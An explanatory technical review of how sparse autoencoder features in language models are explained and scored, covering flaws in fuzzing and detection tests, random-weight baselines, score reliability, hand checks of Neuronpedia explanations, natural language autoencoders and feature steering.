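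EleutherAI has also tried generation scoring, another way to catch explanations that are too broad. A model writes ten passages that should activate the feature, and the score is the number that do. If a feature activates on "stop" only in sentences with "don't" or "won't", a model given the explanation "the word 'stop'" would probably write some passages without either word, and these would fail. But an explanation that is too narrow can still get full marks, because the method doesn't test the cases that the explanation leaves out. In a test on 300 explanations of GPT-2 features, a significant fraction led to no activating passages, though the model that wrote the passages may have been part of the reason.

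McDougall and colleagues scored explanations for Gemma Scope 2 with their own yes-or-no test, which is similar to detection and uses a shuffled list of passages. Unlike the explainer in Paulo and colleagues' main tests, theirs received non-activating passages as well as activating ones, which could help it avoid overly broad descriptions. The test doesn't check whether an explanation identifies the right tokens. Its scores aren't directly comparable with those from Delphi or Neuronpedia, because the prompts and explanation methods differ.

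## How far can the scores and the stored explanations be trusted?

Explanations often contain information about when a feature is active, but a high score is weak evidence that a particular explanation is right. Scores depend heavily on how researchers build the test, and even features of a model with random weights can score well. A research team read 200 of Neuronpedia's explanations for one Gemma 3 SAE and found that only 23 features had both a clear pattern and an accurate explanation.

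### A high score without reading the explanation

In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether the marked tokens in a snippet fit an explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that on Neuronpedia, a scorer can nearly always work out the correct answer from the marks alone. The study covers 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 randomly chosen features of a GPT-2 Small SAE. A rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the center token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models that scored the explanations.

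The rule works because of how the software prepares the snippets. Most are 17 tokens long, and the software cuts the activating ones around the token where the feature is most active. In 91.3% of the activating snippets, that token is the ninth, which is the center. The software then marks every token with at least 30% of the snippet's maximum activation, which nearly always includes the center. Each run has 20 activating snippets and five non-activating ones, far fewer than the 200 passages in Paulo and colleagues' main tests.

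A non-activating snippet has no active tokens to mark, so the software picks positions with a random number generator. But it resets the generator to the same starting value for each snippet, so the marks fall in the same positions, which almost never include the center. For example, three activating snippets might have marks at position 9, at 9 and 10, and at 8 and 9, while every non-activating snippet in the run has marks at 2, 5, 12 and 14.

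The number of marks also gives away which snippets are activating. Each non-activating snippet gets as many marks as the average number of active tokens in the activating snippets, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, which are not marked in the activating snippets. Non-activating snippets therefore had 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 for activating ones. A rule that used only the number of marks reached 0.969.

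Neuronpedia stores the text, the activations and the scorer's answers, but not the marks. Chen rebuilt the marks from the scoring software's code, after inferring which version Neuronpedia had used. A wrong guess would affect only where the marks fall in non-activating snippets. If those positions were random, 3.6 marks in a 17-token snippet would include its center about 21% of the time, and the center rule would wrongly accept those snippets. Chen calculates that the rule's balanced accuracy would then be 0.880, still above the language models' average. But it would beat them on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance. The count rule is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the marks' positions.

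Few Gemma features have a stored fuzzing score. Chen checked the first 1,200 features of a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and found stored runs for only 12. These newer runs use 127-token snippets in which the peak can fall anywhere, so the center rule scores 0.552, little better than guessing. The count rule still works, because non-activating snippets have about twice as many marks as activating ones.

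| Test data | Rule that ignores the explanation | Rule's score | Language models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, 500 GPT-2 Small features | "yes" if the center token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, 12 Gemma 2 2B features | "yes" if the number of marks differs from the non-activating snippets' | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Fuzzing items built with current Delphi, 50 GPT-2 Small features | "yes" if position 24 has no mark | 0.978 | – |
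| OpenAI's simulation data, 400 GPT-2 XL neurons | predict activity throughout the first five passages | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The last row gives correlations instead of balanced accuracies. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five strongest passages first, so the order reveals where most of the activity is. GPT-4 made its predictions without seeing this order, so the comparison shows only how easy it is to reach a score of 0.160.

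Chen also found that 10 of the 50 activating passages Delphi used to test each feature's explanation had already been shown to the explainer. The test is meant to use new text, so this overlap could favor explanations that fit only the examples they came from.

### Did the scorers use the marks?

Chen found no sign that the language models used the center mark, but few cases could have shown it. In the runs for the SAE's first 50 features, the center mark pointed to the wrong answer on only 16 snippets per scorer. A scorer that followed the mark would have got all 16 wrong. The three scorers got 14, 14 and 15 right.

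It is less clear whether the scorers used the number of marks. They did somewhat better on features where the count rule also did better, with a correlation of about 0.3. They may have noticed the number of marks, or features with a few sharp activations may be easier to recognize.

Another test used Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed set of answers, to simulate the activations of 49 features. Its average correlation was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's snippets and 0.331 on newly cut text where the peaks fell in random places. The new snippets were also longer and had a different mix of active and inactive text, so the position of the peak may not explain the whole drop. The two sets of scores ranked the features fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Flawed test data may therefore inflate scores without greatly changing which explanations look best.

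The same experiment provides some of the best evidence that explanations are informative. When Chen gave Jev explanations of other features, its score on the new text fell from 0.331 to 0.013. Llama 3.1 8B's score similarly fell from 0.194 to 0.019.

### How to fix the tests

To see how to fix fuzzing, let p be the share of activating snippets with a mark at the center, and q the share of non-activating ones. The center rule's balanced accuracy is:

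½ (p + (1 − q)) = ½ (1 + p − q)

With p at 0.96 and q at 0, this is 0.98. If p and q are equal, it is 0.5, the same as guessing. Chen therefore proposes copying the marks for each non-activating snippet from a randomly chosen activating snippet of the same feature, which would make the positions and number of marks useless as clues. Chen derived this fix mathematically but has not yet built a test with it.

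Chen tested a fix for the peak's position by cutting ordinary text at random points around the peak. On these snippets, predicting activity only at the center gave a correlation of 0.003. Rebuilding such a test requires running the model with the start-of-text marker. Without it, Chen's activations for Neuronpedia's snippets had a median correlation of 0.08 with the stored values, compared with 0.98 when it was included.

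Chen also recommends publishing each score next to the best score from a rule that ignores the explanation. A score of 0.84 would be impressive if that rule scored 0.50, but it would be little evidence that the explanation is good if the rule scored 0.98.

### Features of a model that has learned nothing

A fair test can still give high scores to uninteresting features. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They used Llama 3.1 70B to explain and score 100 features from each SAE. Fuzzing scores for the random models were often close to those for the trained ones, and at the largest model size the curves for the two overlapped.

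In Paulo and colleagues' comparison, the random baseline that scored low was an untrained SAE applied to a trained language model. Heap and colleagues trained their SAEs normally, but on untrained models.

The SAEs could still find features because a random network processes the same word in a similar way each time. In a random model, one feature was active on the word "small" and others on "papers" or "tasks". Such features are easy to explain, but they come from the text rather than from anything the model learned. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time the token appeared. The scores then fell to about chance.

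Heap and colleagues could distinguish the two kinds of model by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If p_t is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, the spread is the entropy:

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A feature active only on "small" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activity is split equally between four words has 2 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some features with high entropy also had high scores. In random models, entropy stayed low, and features spread over more tokens tended to have worse explanations. A high score for a feature that covers many different words is therefore better evidence that the model learned something than the same score for a single-word feature.

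Earlier studies found clearer differences between trained and random models. Anthropic reported that explanation scores separated trained one-layer models from random ones. SAEs also recovered much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for random versions of the smallest Pythia models, but the gap narrowed as the models got larger. They suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts aren't necessarily rare, while many word meanings are. They conclude only that average scores can't prove that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

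### Autoencoders with partly random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with versions whose encoder or decoder directions stayed at or near their random starting values. GPT-4o mini explained 200 features from each SAE and then tried to tell 50 activating passages from 50 others.

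| Version | Restriction | Variance explained, JumpReLU | Explanation score, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | none | 85% | 0.90 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | each decoder direction stays close to its random start | 79% | 0.88 |
| Frozen decoder | decoder directions never change | 58% | – |
| Frozen encoder | encoder directions never change | 60% | about 30% of features above 0.7 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored almost as well as the fully trained one, but its features are not really random. "Close" means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction. If r is that direction and u is any direction at right angles to it, training can produce:

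d = 0.8r + 0.6u

The resulting direction has a similarity of 0.6 with u, which training can set freely. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 numbers, and two unrelated directions of that length typically have a similarity of around 0.02. The decoder can therefore learn a lot within the limit, and the encoder has no limit. The finding shows that the score barely distinguishes partly learned decoder directions from fully learned ones.

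The frozen encoder is a stricter test, because its random directions largely determine which text activates each feature, and training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder. Even so, about 30% of the features had explanations that scored above 0.7. A score of 0.7 for one feature is therefore weak evidence that the SAE learned that feature. With a frozen encoder, it is much harder to match the average score of fully trained SAEs.

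Korznikov and colleagues found similar results on other benchmarks. On RAVEL, the fact-editing test, the soft-frozen SAEs did as well as the fully trained ones. They describe their work as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs, and suggest that developers of new SAE designs show that their designs clearly outperform these baselines.

### Would the same feature get the same score again?

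Often it would not. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored features of Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, a Swiss language model, while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = between-feature variance / (between-feature variance + within-feature variance)

Suppose scores vary between features with a variance of 0.01, and repeated scores for the same feature vary with a variance of 0.03. The ICC is then 0.25, so differences between features account for only a quarter of the variance. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good. Each table cell gives Pythia first and Apertus second.

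| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random choice of activating examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

The row for the random choice of examples is the most worrying, because scores shouldn't depend on which examples a researcher draws from the same collection. Differences between text collections are easier to explain, since a feature for programming code may have few good examples on Wikipedia, but scores were also inconsistent between two general collections, the Pile and C4.

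Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording of the explanation changed. This weakens the case for fuzzing, which Paulo and colleagues had found agreed best with human ratings. However, a low ICC can also occur when all the features have similar scores, because even small random changes then make up most of the variation, so the fuzzing figures may overstate how much the scores moved.

Average scores were steadier than individual ones. For Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. Lists of the best features were much less stable. With a new draw of examples, the top 10 features by simulation or detection score overlapped with the old top 10 about as little as two random picks of 10 from 250 features would (0.4 features on average), or even less. Picking the highest-scoring features for closer study is therefore close to picking at random,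 unless the scores are averaged over several draws.

The choice of SAE architecture explained at most 11% of the variation in scores, less than the other choices combined, possibly in part because the three architectures in the study produce similarly interpretable features. The study also used only one scorer and one layer per model, and neither model was a Gemma or Llama. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with several random draws before comparing SAEs. They suggest requiring an ICC of at least 0.5 and top lists that overlap at least twice as much as they would by chance.

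### Two hundred stored explanations, read by hand

Reading explanations next to the text that activates each feature avoids some of these problems. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAEVerbalizer* to get reliable explanations for training a model that explains features from their decoder directions. They picked 200 features at random from a Gemma Scope 2 SAE for the Gemma 3 27B chat model (layer 31, width 262k, medium L0), one of the SAEs that Google DeepMind recommends as a starting point.

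| What the readers found | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No coherent pattern in the top-activating examples | 155 | 77.5% |
| A coherent pattern and an accurate explanation | 23 | 11.5% |
| A coherent pattern but an inaccurate explanation | 22 | 11% |

Even when a feature had a pattern to describe, Neuronpedia's explanation was right only about half the time. Because the check covered just 200 features, random sampling alone leaves a 95% range of about 8% to 17% for the share with both a pattern and an accurate explanation. The readers' judgments add more uncertainty, and Meng and colleagues give no criteria for a coherent pattern and no figures for how often different readers agreed.

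The result also comes from one team and one SAE, which may be unusually bad. Meng and colleagues later used a language model, Qwen3 30B, to filter explanations for several SAEs. An explanation passed if the examples had a consistent pattern, the wording was specific, and at least 87.5% of the examples matched it. If the filter covered each whole SAE, the sizes of the resulting datasets roughly show how many explanations passed at each layer of the 27B chat model.

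| Layer | Explanations that passed | Share of the SAE's features |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | at least 50,200 | at least 19% |
| 31 | 14,200 to 26,200 | 5% to 10% |
| 40 | 26,200 to 50,200 | 10% to 19% |
| 53 | 26,200 to 50,200 | 10% to 19% |

Layer 31 had the fewest explanations that passed the filter, so 11.5% may be too low for the other layers. But the filter still rejected most explanations at layers 40 and 53. At layer 31, the filter's results are close to those of the manual check, which makes it less likely that the human readers were too strict.

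For Llama Scope, He and colleagues found that only about 10% of the features they checked by hand were uninterpretable. The two checks used different models, SAEs and readers, so we can't attribute the gap to the SAEs alone. But the gap does mean 77.5% shouldn't be treated as typical of public SAEs.

Lower-numbered features, which Matryoshka training makes more general, more often had explanations that passed the filter. In Gemma Scope 2, a low-numbered feature is therefore a somewhat safer choice than one from the end of the list.

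### No pattern, a wrong explanation or one that is too broad

A bad explanation can have three causes, and each needs a different response:

| Problem | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No clear pattern | The strongest examples have nothing obvious in common | Try other text and look at what the feature does to the output |
| Wrong explanation | "Citation numbers" for a feature that activates just before an 8 | Explain the feature again with a better prompt or explainer |
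| Too broad | "Lasting, enduring, eternal states" for a feature active on the word "forever" | Test text that fits the explanation but may not activate the feature |

If a feature's examples really have nothing in common, a better explainer won't help. But a feature whose examples show no clear pattern may still be meaningful. Some features are easier to understand from their effect on the output, and others may depend on text that a short excerpt leaves out. Meng and colleagues' check doesn't show how many of the 155 features were of these kinds.

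The 22 inaccurate explanations are probably the easiest to replace, because readers could see the right pattern. Wrong explanations also cause problems when researchers treat Neuronpedia's text as the correct answers. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on Neuronpedia's explanations for Llama Scope and tested them on 1,550 other features. On simulation, the best model's explanations had an average correlation of 0.456, compared with 0.433 for Neuronpedia's. The difference is small, and the simulator had also learned from Neuronpedia explanations, but an answer that differs from Neuronpedia's may sometimes be better.

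Explanations that are **too broad** are the hardest to notice, because they fit all the top-activating examples. The feature in the table is from one of the Gemma 3 SAEs that Meng and colleagues studied, and its strongest token is always "forever". A sentence about an enduring friendship fits the explanation but may not activate the feature. Some of the 23 explanations that the team judged accurate could have this problem, since reading top examples can't reveal it.

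Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, make the same criticism of studies that ask people to rate explanations against the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, because such ratings measure only recall. For image models, they instead had people label whether a concept appears in a wide range of images, then compared those labels with the neuron's activity.

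Labeling a whole dataset to test one explanation would cost about $600 with three raters per image, and raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 10 of 10,000 images, a single rater with that error rate would correctly find about nine of them and wrongly report about 1,300 others. Oikarinen and colleagues cut the cost by a factor of about 150 by choosing the most informative images and statistically combining several people's answers. A similar approach might work for text, but their results don't show how accurate Neuronpedia's explanations are.

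The main proposal for SAE features in language models is to look for counterexamples. McCann's *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) credits Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi's *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025) with formalizing the bias of detection scores toward recall. Ma et al.'s remedy, which resembles Delphi's harder test, checks explanations on passages that don't activate the feature but are similar in meaning to those that do. For the "forever" feature, these could include passages about permanent jobs or eternal life.

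### One explanation for many features

An explanation can be accurate and still not identify a feature. McCann examined 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers had labeled by hand. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features.

Some of these features may differ in ways the label leaves out. The researchers' notes for "plural nouns" mention algebra, scientific writing and several languages. If n_a features share label a, and there are N features in total, the average uncertainty that remains after reading a label is:

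Σ (n_a / N) log₂ n_a

For the 722 features, this is 2.85 bits, equivalent to choosing between about seven equally likely features. The figure is probably higher than for a random sample, because many of the features here concern singular and plural grammar. More than half of the repeated labels covered more than one layer, so giving the layer would resolve some of the ambiguity. McCann expects machine-written explanations to overlap at least as much, but didn't test any. Neuronpedia does have some that overlap, such as those for the three "cute" features at different layers of the Llama 3.1 8B chat model.

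Ordinary scores can't detect this problem, because "plural nouns" may predict the activity of all 101 features well. McCann proposes comparing each feature with others that are active on much of the same text. The scorer gets one passage that activates only the target feature and one that activates only a similar feature, and chooses which fits the explanation better. With eight similar features and four pairs of passages for each, the test costs about 32 times as much as a detection score. That is too expensive for millions of features, but affordable for someone checking whether the explanations of a few promising features fit similar features equally well.

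## Can a feature be explained without reading its top-activating text?

A feature can often be explained, at least roughly, without reading its top-activating text. Its decoder direction shows which words it promotes, and some researchers have trained language models to describe such directions in plain English. These methods don't need a new search through a corpus for every SAE. But the activating text still adds information, and the best descriptions in one of the main studies used both the direction and the text.

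Top-activating examples show when a feature is active, but not how it affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Only the two facts together suggest that the feature relates to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The examples also depend on the corpus, so a feature can get a different explanation from a different corpus, or none if it never activates there.

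### Descriptions based on the output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two methods that start from a feature's effects:

- **VocabProj** uses the same calculation as Neuronpedia's top logits, with the model's final normalization step added. It gives an explainer the 50 highest-scoring tokens and the 50 lowest, but no activating text.
- **TokenChange** runs 32 random passages of 32 tokens through the model, with and without the feature fixed at a high value. The explainer gets the tokens whose logits changed most on average. Unlike VocabProj, this includes effects that pass through later layers.

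They compared the results with Neuronpedia's existing explanations on two tests. In the input test, a language model reads a description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the first five produce higher activations on average. It fails if none of the ten activates the feature, so scores can be well below 50%. In the output test, a judge reads three sets of text from the model being explained, one written with the feature amplified and two with other features amplified, and picks the set that fits the description, which guessing would get right 33% of the time.

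The table shows the percentage of residual-stream features that passed, with the input test first and the output test second.

| Description based on | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| top-activating examples | 56.6, 49.2 | 30.3, 71.8 |
| VocabProj | 50.1, 56.5 | 18.2, 64.2 |
| TokenChange | 44.7, 54.9 | 21.4, 72.0 |
| all three, in one prompt | 66.6, 64.9 | 36.0, 71.2 |
| all three, descriptions joined together | 57.7, 66.9 | 28.5, 75.4 |

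For Gemma, the output-based methods did better on the output test and worse on the input test, as expected. For Llama, they had no clear advantage on either. Combining the methods helped on both models. The output test is fairly noisy. Results were weaker for Gemma's MLP SAEs, where no method passed the output test more than half the time.

The two kinds of description often agree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them for 100 Gemma Scope features whose descriptions had passed the tests. The descriptions were similar in 41% of cases, and in 23% the output-based one was a more general version of the other. In another 23% they described different aspects of the feature that made sense together, and in 13% they had no clear connection.

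Output-based descriptions can also help with features that seem dead. The researchers took 1,850 Gemma 2 2B features with no activations on Neuronpedia and tried up to 1,600 prompts on each, based on the tokens from VocabProj and TokenChange. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features but only 9% of the MLP ones. Most of the successful prompts were just the start-of-text marker and one other token. This shows that the features can activate, but not that they do so in ordinary text. VocabProj would be a first step that takes little compute for features that Neuronpedia has no examples of, such as 131024 in the Gemma 4 31B SAE.

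Neither method works well for features that are hard to express in words, such as one that tracks a token's position. The explainer's prompt also didn't distinguish between promoting a concept and suppressing it, a difference that matters a lot when steering with the feature.

### Reading a feature's role from the weights

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) also uses no explainer. It compares a feature's encoder direction with the model's input vectors for each token to find which tokens activate the feature, and its decoder direction with the output vectors to find which tokens it promotes. The result is a list of tokens. One feature at layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled", and another promotes "your" in several languages.

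Liu and Deng call a feature "semantic" if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of Gemma 2 features met all three conditions on the output side. That share depends on cutoffs they chose by inspecting features, so the pattern across layers is more informative than the percentage. In Gemma, semantic features were most common in early and late layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, early features matched input tokens and late ones matched output tokens. The models probably differ because Gemma uses the same vectors for input and output tokens, while Llama has separate ones.

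To check the lists, Liu and Deng switched off 100 semantic features per layer and measured the change in the logit of each feature's top token. The change was larger for the semantic feature than for a comparable non-semantic one in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. They ran this check on each feature's most activating prompt, so it required text, although producing the lists did not.

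The same approach finds features that affect attention. An attention head compares a query vector for the current token with key vectors for earlier tokens, and takes most of its information from the best matches. Liu and Deng multiplied decoder directions by the next layer's query and key matrices, and found features that focus a head on a few other features. In each group they tested, switching off one of these features changed the head's attention by a median of at least 43 times as much as switching off a comparable feature.

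An explanation of the text that activates such a feature could be accurate and still miss the feature's main function. Some features whose top examples have no obvious pattern may be like this, but Liu and Deng didn't test that.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The **verbalizer** takes an activation h and writes a description z. The **reconstructor** reads only z and produces an activation. Training tries to make the result close to the original:

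L = ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

An ordinary SAE has the same goal, but passes the information through a list of feature values instead of a paragraph. Training has three parts:

1. Claude writes summaries of text snippets, and both copies learn from them. Without this step, the verbalizer produces nonsense.
2. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely.
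3. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to turn the current descriptions into more accurate activations.

The NLAs in the paper explained 60% to 80% of the variance in activations. Neuronpedia runs Anthropic's versions for the Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B chat models, and judging by their names, they cover layers 41 and 53 respectively. The most convenient SAEs for these models are at nearby layers. Google DeepMind's medium-L0 SAEs for the 27B model include layer 40 but not 41, and Goodfire's SAE for the 70B model is at layer 50.

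The main problem is confabulation, or invented details in the descriptions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about finer details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend looking for themes, and trusting a claim more if it appears in the descriptions of several nearby tokens.

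Good reconstruction doesn't rule out confabulation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on Qwen2.5 7B in which Claude's initial summaries were deliberately false. The resulting natural language autoencoder (NLA) explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal one, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning also reduced the normal NLA's plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%. The last token may be enough for a decent reconstruction, and even the false summaries usually quoted it correctly. Qwen2.5 7B is a small, older model, and the NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more plausible claims despite reconstructing activations less well.

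### What happened when Neuronpedia gave SAE directions to an NLA?

Lin and Chanin tried giving the verbalizer a feature's vector instead of an activation. The verbalizer produced "passable explanations for some SAE features", some of which matched the top-activating text or the existing explanation. They call the trial very unscientific, give no success rate, and say they don't know why it sometimes works. An activation normally combines many features, so a single feature's direction is an unusual input for an NLA.

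They also added three ways to score existing explanations with an NLA:

| Score | What it compares | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| `nla_reconstructor` | the feature's vector and the vector the reconstructor produces from the explanation | almost always very low scores |
| `nla_verbalizer` | the meaning of the explanation and of the verbalizer's description | okay |
| `nla_verbalizer_last` | the same, using only the description's last paragraph | slightly better |

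Lin and Chanin suspect that the first method has a conceptual error, perhaps because a feature's vector is too different from a real activation. The third method works only because these NLAs happen to write three paragraphs and describe the token itself in the last one. The second and third scores measure whether two machine-written texts agree, so an explanation can score well even when both texts are wrong.

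Confabulation is harder to spot when the method is applied to a feature's direction than in normal use. The direction doesn't come from any particular passage, so a researcher can't check a claim against source text or see whether descriptions of nearby tokens repeat it. The researcher can compare the description with the feature's top-activating examples, but the method was supposed to make those unnecessary.

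### Training a model to explain decoder directions

Meng and colleagues trained a model specifically for this task. Their method, SAEVerbalizer, has four steps:

1. Give a Gemma 3 chat model a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation. The prompt is the same for every feature.
2. At the SAE's own layer, add the feature's decoder direction to the activations of a few tokens in the prompt.
3. Let the later layers process the changed activations and write an explanation.
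4. Finetune those later layers until the output resembles Neuronpedia's explanation, using only explanations that passed a quality filter.

The earlier layers stay frozen, so the activations at the SAE's layer keep their original meaning. If h is one of those activations, n is the average length of the activations at the chosen tokens, and v is the decoder direction scaled to length 1, then step 2 replaces h with:

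h′ = h + 0.2nv

If the average length is 1,000, the feature adds a vector of length 200. Results were similar at strengths from 0.1 to 1 but much worse at 0.01.

Meng and colleagues tested the method on features outside the training set by having a language model judge whether each new explanation agreed with Neuronpedia's. The table gives the agreement rate after training on 12,000 explanations. The first figure in each cell is for features from the whole SAE, and the second is for low-numbered features, which met a stricter quality standard.

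| Depth of the SAE's layer | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 25% | 19.6%, 33.0% | 32.9%, 51.5% | 48.1%, 80.5% |
| about 50% | 18.7%, 27.0% | 29.4%, 44.5% | 39.4%, 62.0% |
| about 65% | 8.9%, 14.5% | 21.9%, 27.5% | 40.3%, 55.5% |
| about 85% | 3.9%, 7.0% | 11.2%, 15.0% | 24.5%, 46.0% |

Larger models did better. Earlier layers also did better, perhaps because more layers remain to process the feature. Each cell uses a different SAE and comes from a single training run, so small differences may not mean much. With 48,000 explanations, the first figure for the best configuration rose from 48.1% to 52.3%. It was 1.6% without finetuning and 36.4% with 1,500 explanations.

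Without further training, the trained model also worked on a 65k-wide SAE at the same layer, with 64.4% agreement. For SAEs from smaller models, Meng and colleagues trained a linear map from the small model's activations to the 27B model's. With this map, the 27B model explained features of the 1B model about as well as a version trained on the 1B model (18.2% compared with 17.6%). For the 4B model, the map did slightly worse.

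Neuronpedia's explanations can be wrong, so agreeing with them doesn't make an explanation correct. A model trained to imitate them can score well by repeating their mistakes, or score lower for a better answer. For one feature, Neuronpedia's explanation is "energetic social activities and atmospheres" and SAEVerbalizer's is "lively atmosphere". The strongest token is always "lively", including in texts about debates and music, so neither explanation is quite right, but SAEVerbalizer's at least includes the word. The test also leaves out the many features whose Neuronpedia explanation failed the filter.

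### Testing explanations on the feature itself

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, a different team from Llama Scope's) describes a similar method that uses the feature's real activations as feedback. The team also began by training a model to imitate Neuronpedia's explanations. The model then wrote several candidate explanations for each feature, and a second model wrote sample texts to fit each candidate. Further training favored candidates whose texts activated the feature strongly over plausible ones whose texts didn't.

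The table shows how reliably text written from an explanation activated the feature, for one layer of each model.

| Explanation | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default | 21.0% | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Neuronpedia's, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 44.4% | 55.7% |
| SAEExplainer's | 46.1% | 53.6% | 58.4% |

Neuronpedia explained one Gemma feature as web development and programming instructions, but the sample text for that explanation did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer explained the feature as the Dart programming language, and its sample text activated the feature more strongly than any example Neuronpedia had stored.

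This is better evidence than agreement with Neuronpedia, but the test is close to what SAEExplainer was trained to do. Like generation scoring, it also favors narrow explanations. SAEExplainer's result on Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test is more convincing, since its training didn't directly reward describing the output. For the same Gemma 2 9B layer, it scored 71.0%, compared with 62.7% for Neuronpedia's default. SAEExplainer did not always beat stronger models, though, and at a second layer of Gemma 2 27B, GPT-5's explanations did slightly better on that test.

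### Costs and uses

| Approach | Setup | Work for each feature | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | a search through a corpus for every SAE | one explanation from a language model | when the feature is strongly active |
| VocabProj | none | one matrix multiplication and one explanation | tokens the feature promotes directly |
| TokenChange | about 1,000 tokens of any text | a short run of the model and one explanation | effects that pass through later layers |
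| Liu and Deng's method | choosing cutoffs | matrix multiplications only | input and output tokens, effects on attention |
| NLA | reinforcement learning on two copies of the model | hundreds of generated tokens | ideas to test by other means |
| SAEVerbalizer | finetuning on thousands of filtered explanations | one short explanation | new SAEs for the same model and layer |
| SAEExplainer | finetuning, plus sample texts to test candidates | one short explanation | specific triggers |

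Anthropic acknowledges that training an NLA is expensive, but using a published one can be cheaper than paying for a frontier model's explanations. Neuronpedia's default limit is 120 requests an hour. At one feature per request, explaining every feature in a 262k-wide SAE would take about three months, so anyone who wants to do this would do better to run the NLA themselves.

When explaining only a few features, it makes sense to start with the top logits and the top-activating examples, since Neuronpedia already has both for most features. If the logits and examples suggest different meanings, both meanings may be right, as with the "trade war" feature.

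## Can the released features steer a model?

Some released features can steer Gemma models toward a topic, but asking for the topic in the prompt usually works better. The main evidence is *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025), a benchmark in which SAE features scored 0.165 out of 2 on average, compared with 0.894 for prompting. Later papers got much higher scores by choosing features more carefully, so the low score was partly due to which features the benchmark used.

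### From an explanation to a steered reply

To steer with a feature, a user searches Neuronpedia's explanations for a concept, takes the decoder direction of a matching feature, and adds a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model writes:

x_steered = x + α m d

Here x is the activation at the SAE's layer, d is the decoder direction, m is the feature's largest recorded activation, and α is a strength the user chooses. Multiplying by m puts features with very different typical values on a similar scale. Wu and colleagues got m from Neuronpedia, as did *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Most methods steer at every token, but that paper steers only at the last token of the prompt.

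The alternative is clamping, which fixes the feature at a chosen value. If f is the feature's current value, the result is:

x_steered = x + (α m − f) d

Suppose m is 5 and α is 1. On a token where the feature already has a value of 2, adding contributes 5d and clamping contributes 3d. Clamping to zero removes the feature. Anthropic has mostly used clamping, but Wu and colleagues found that clamping scored 0.088 on average, about half the score for adding.

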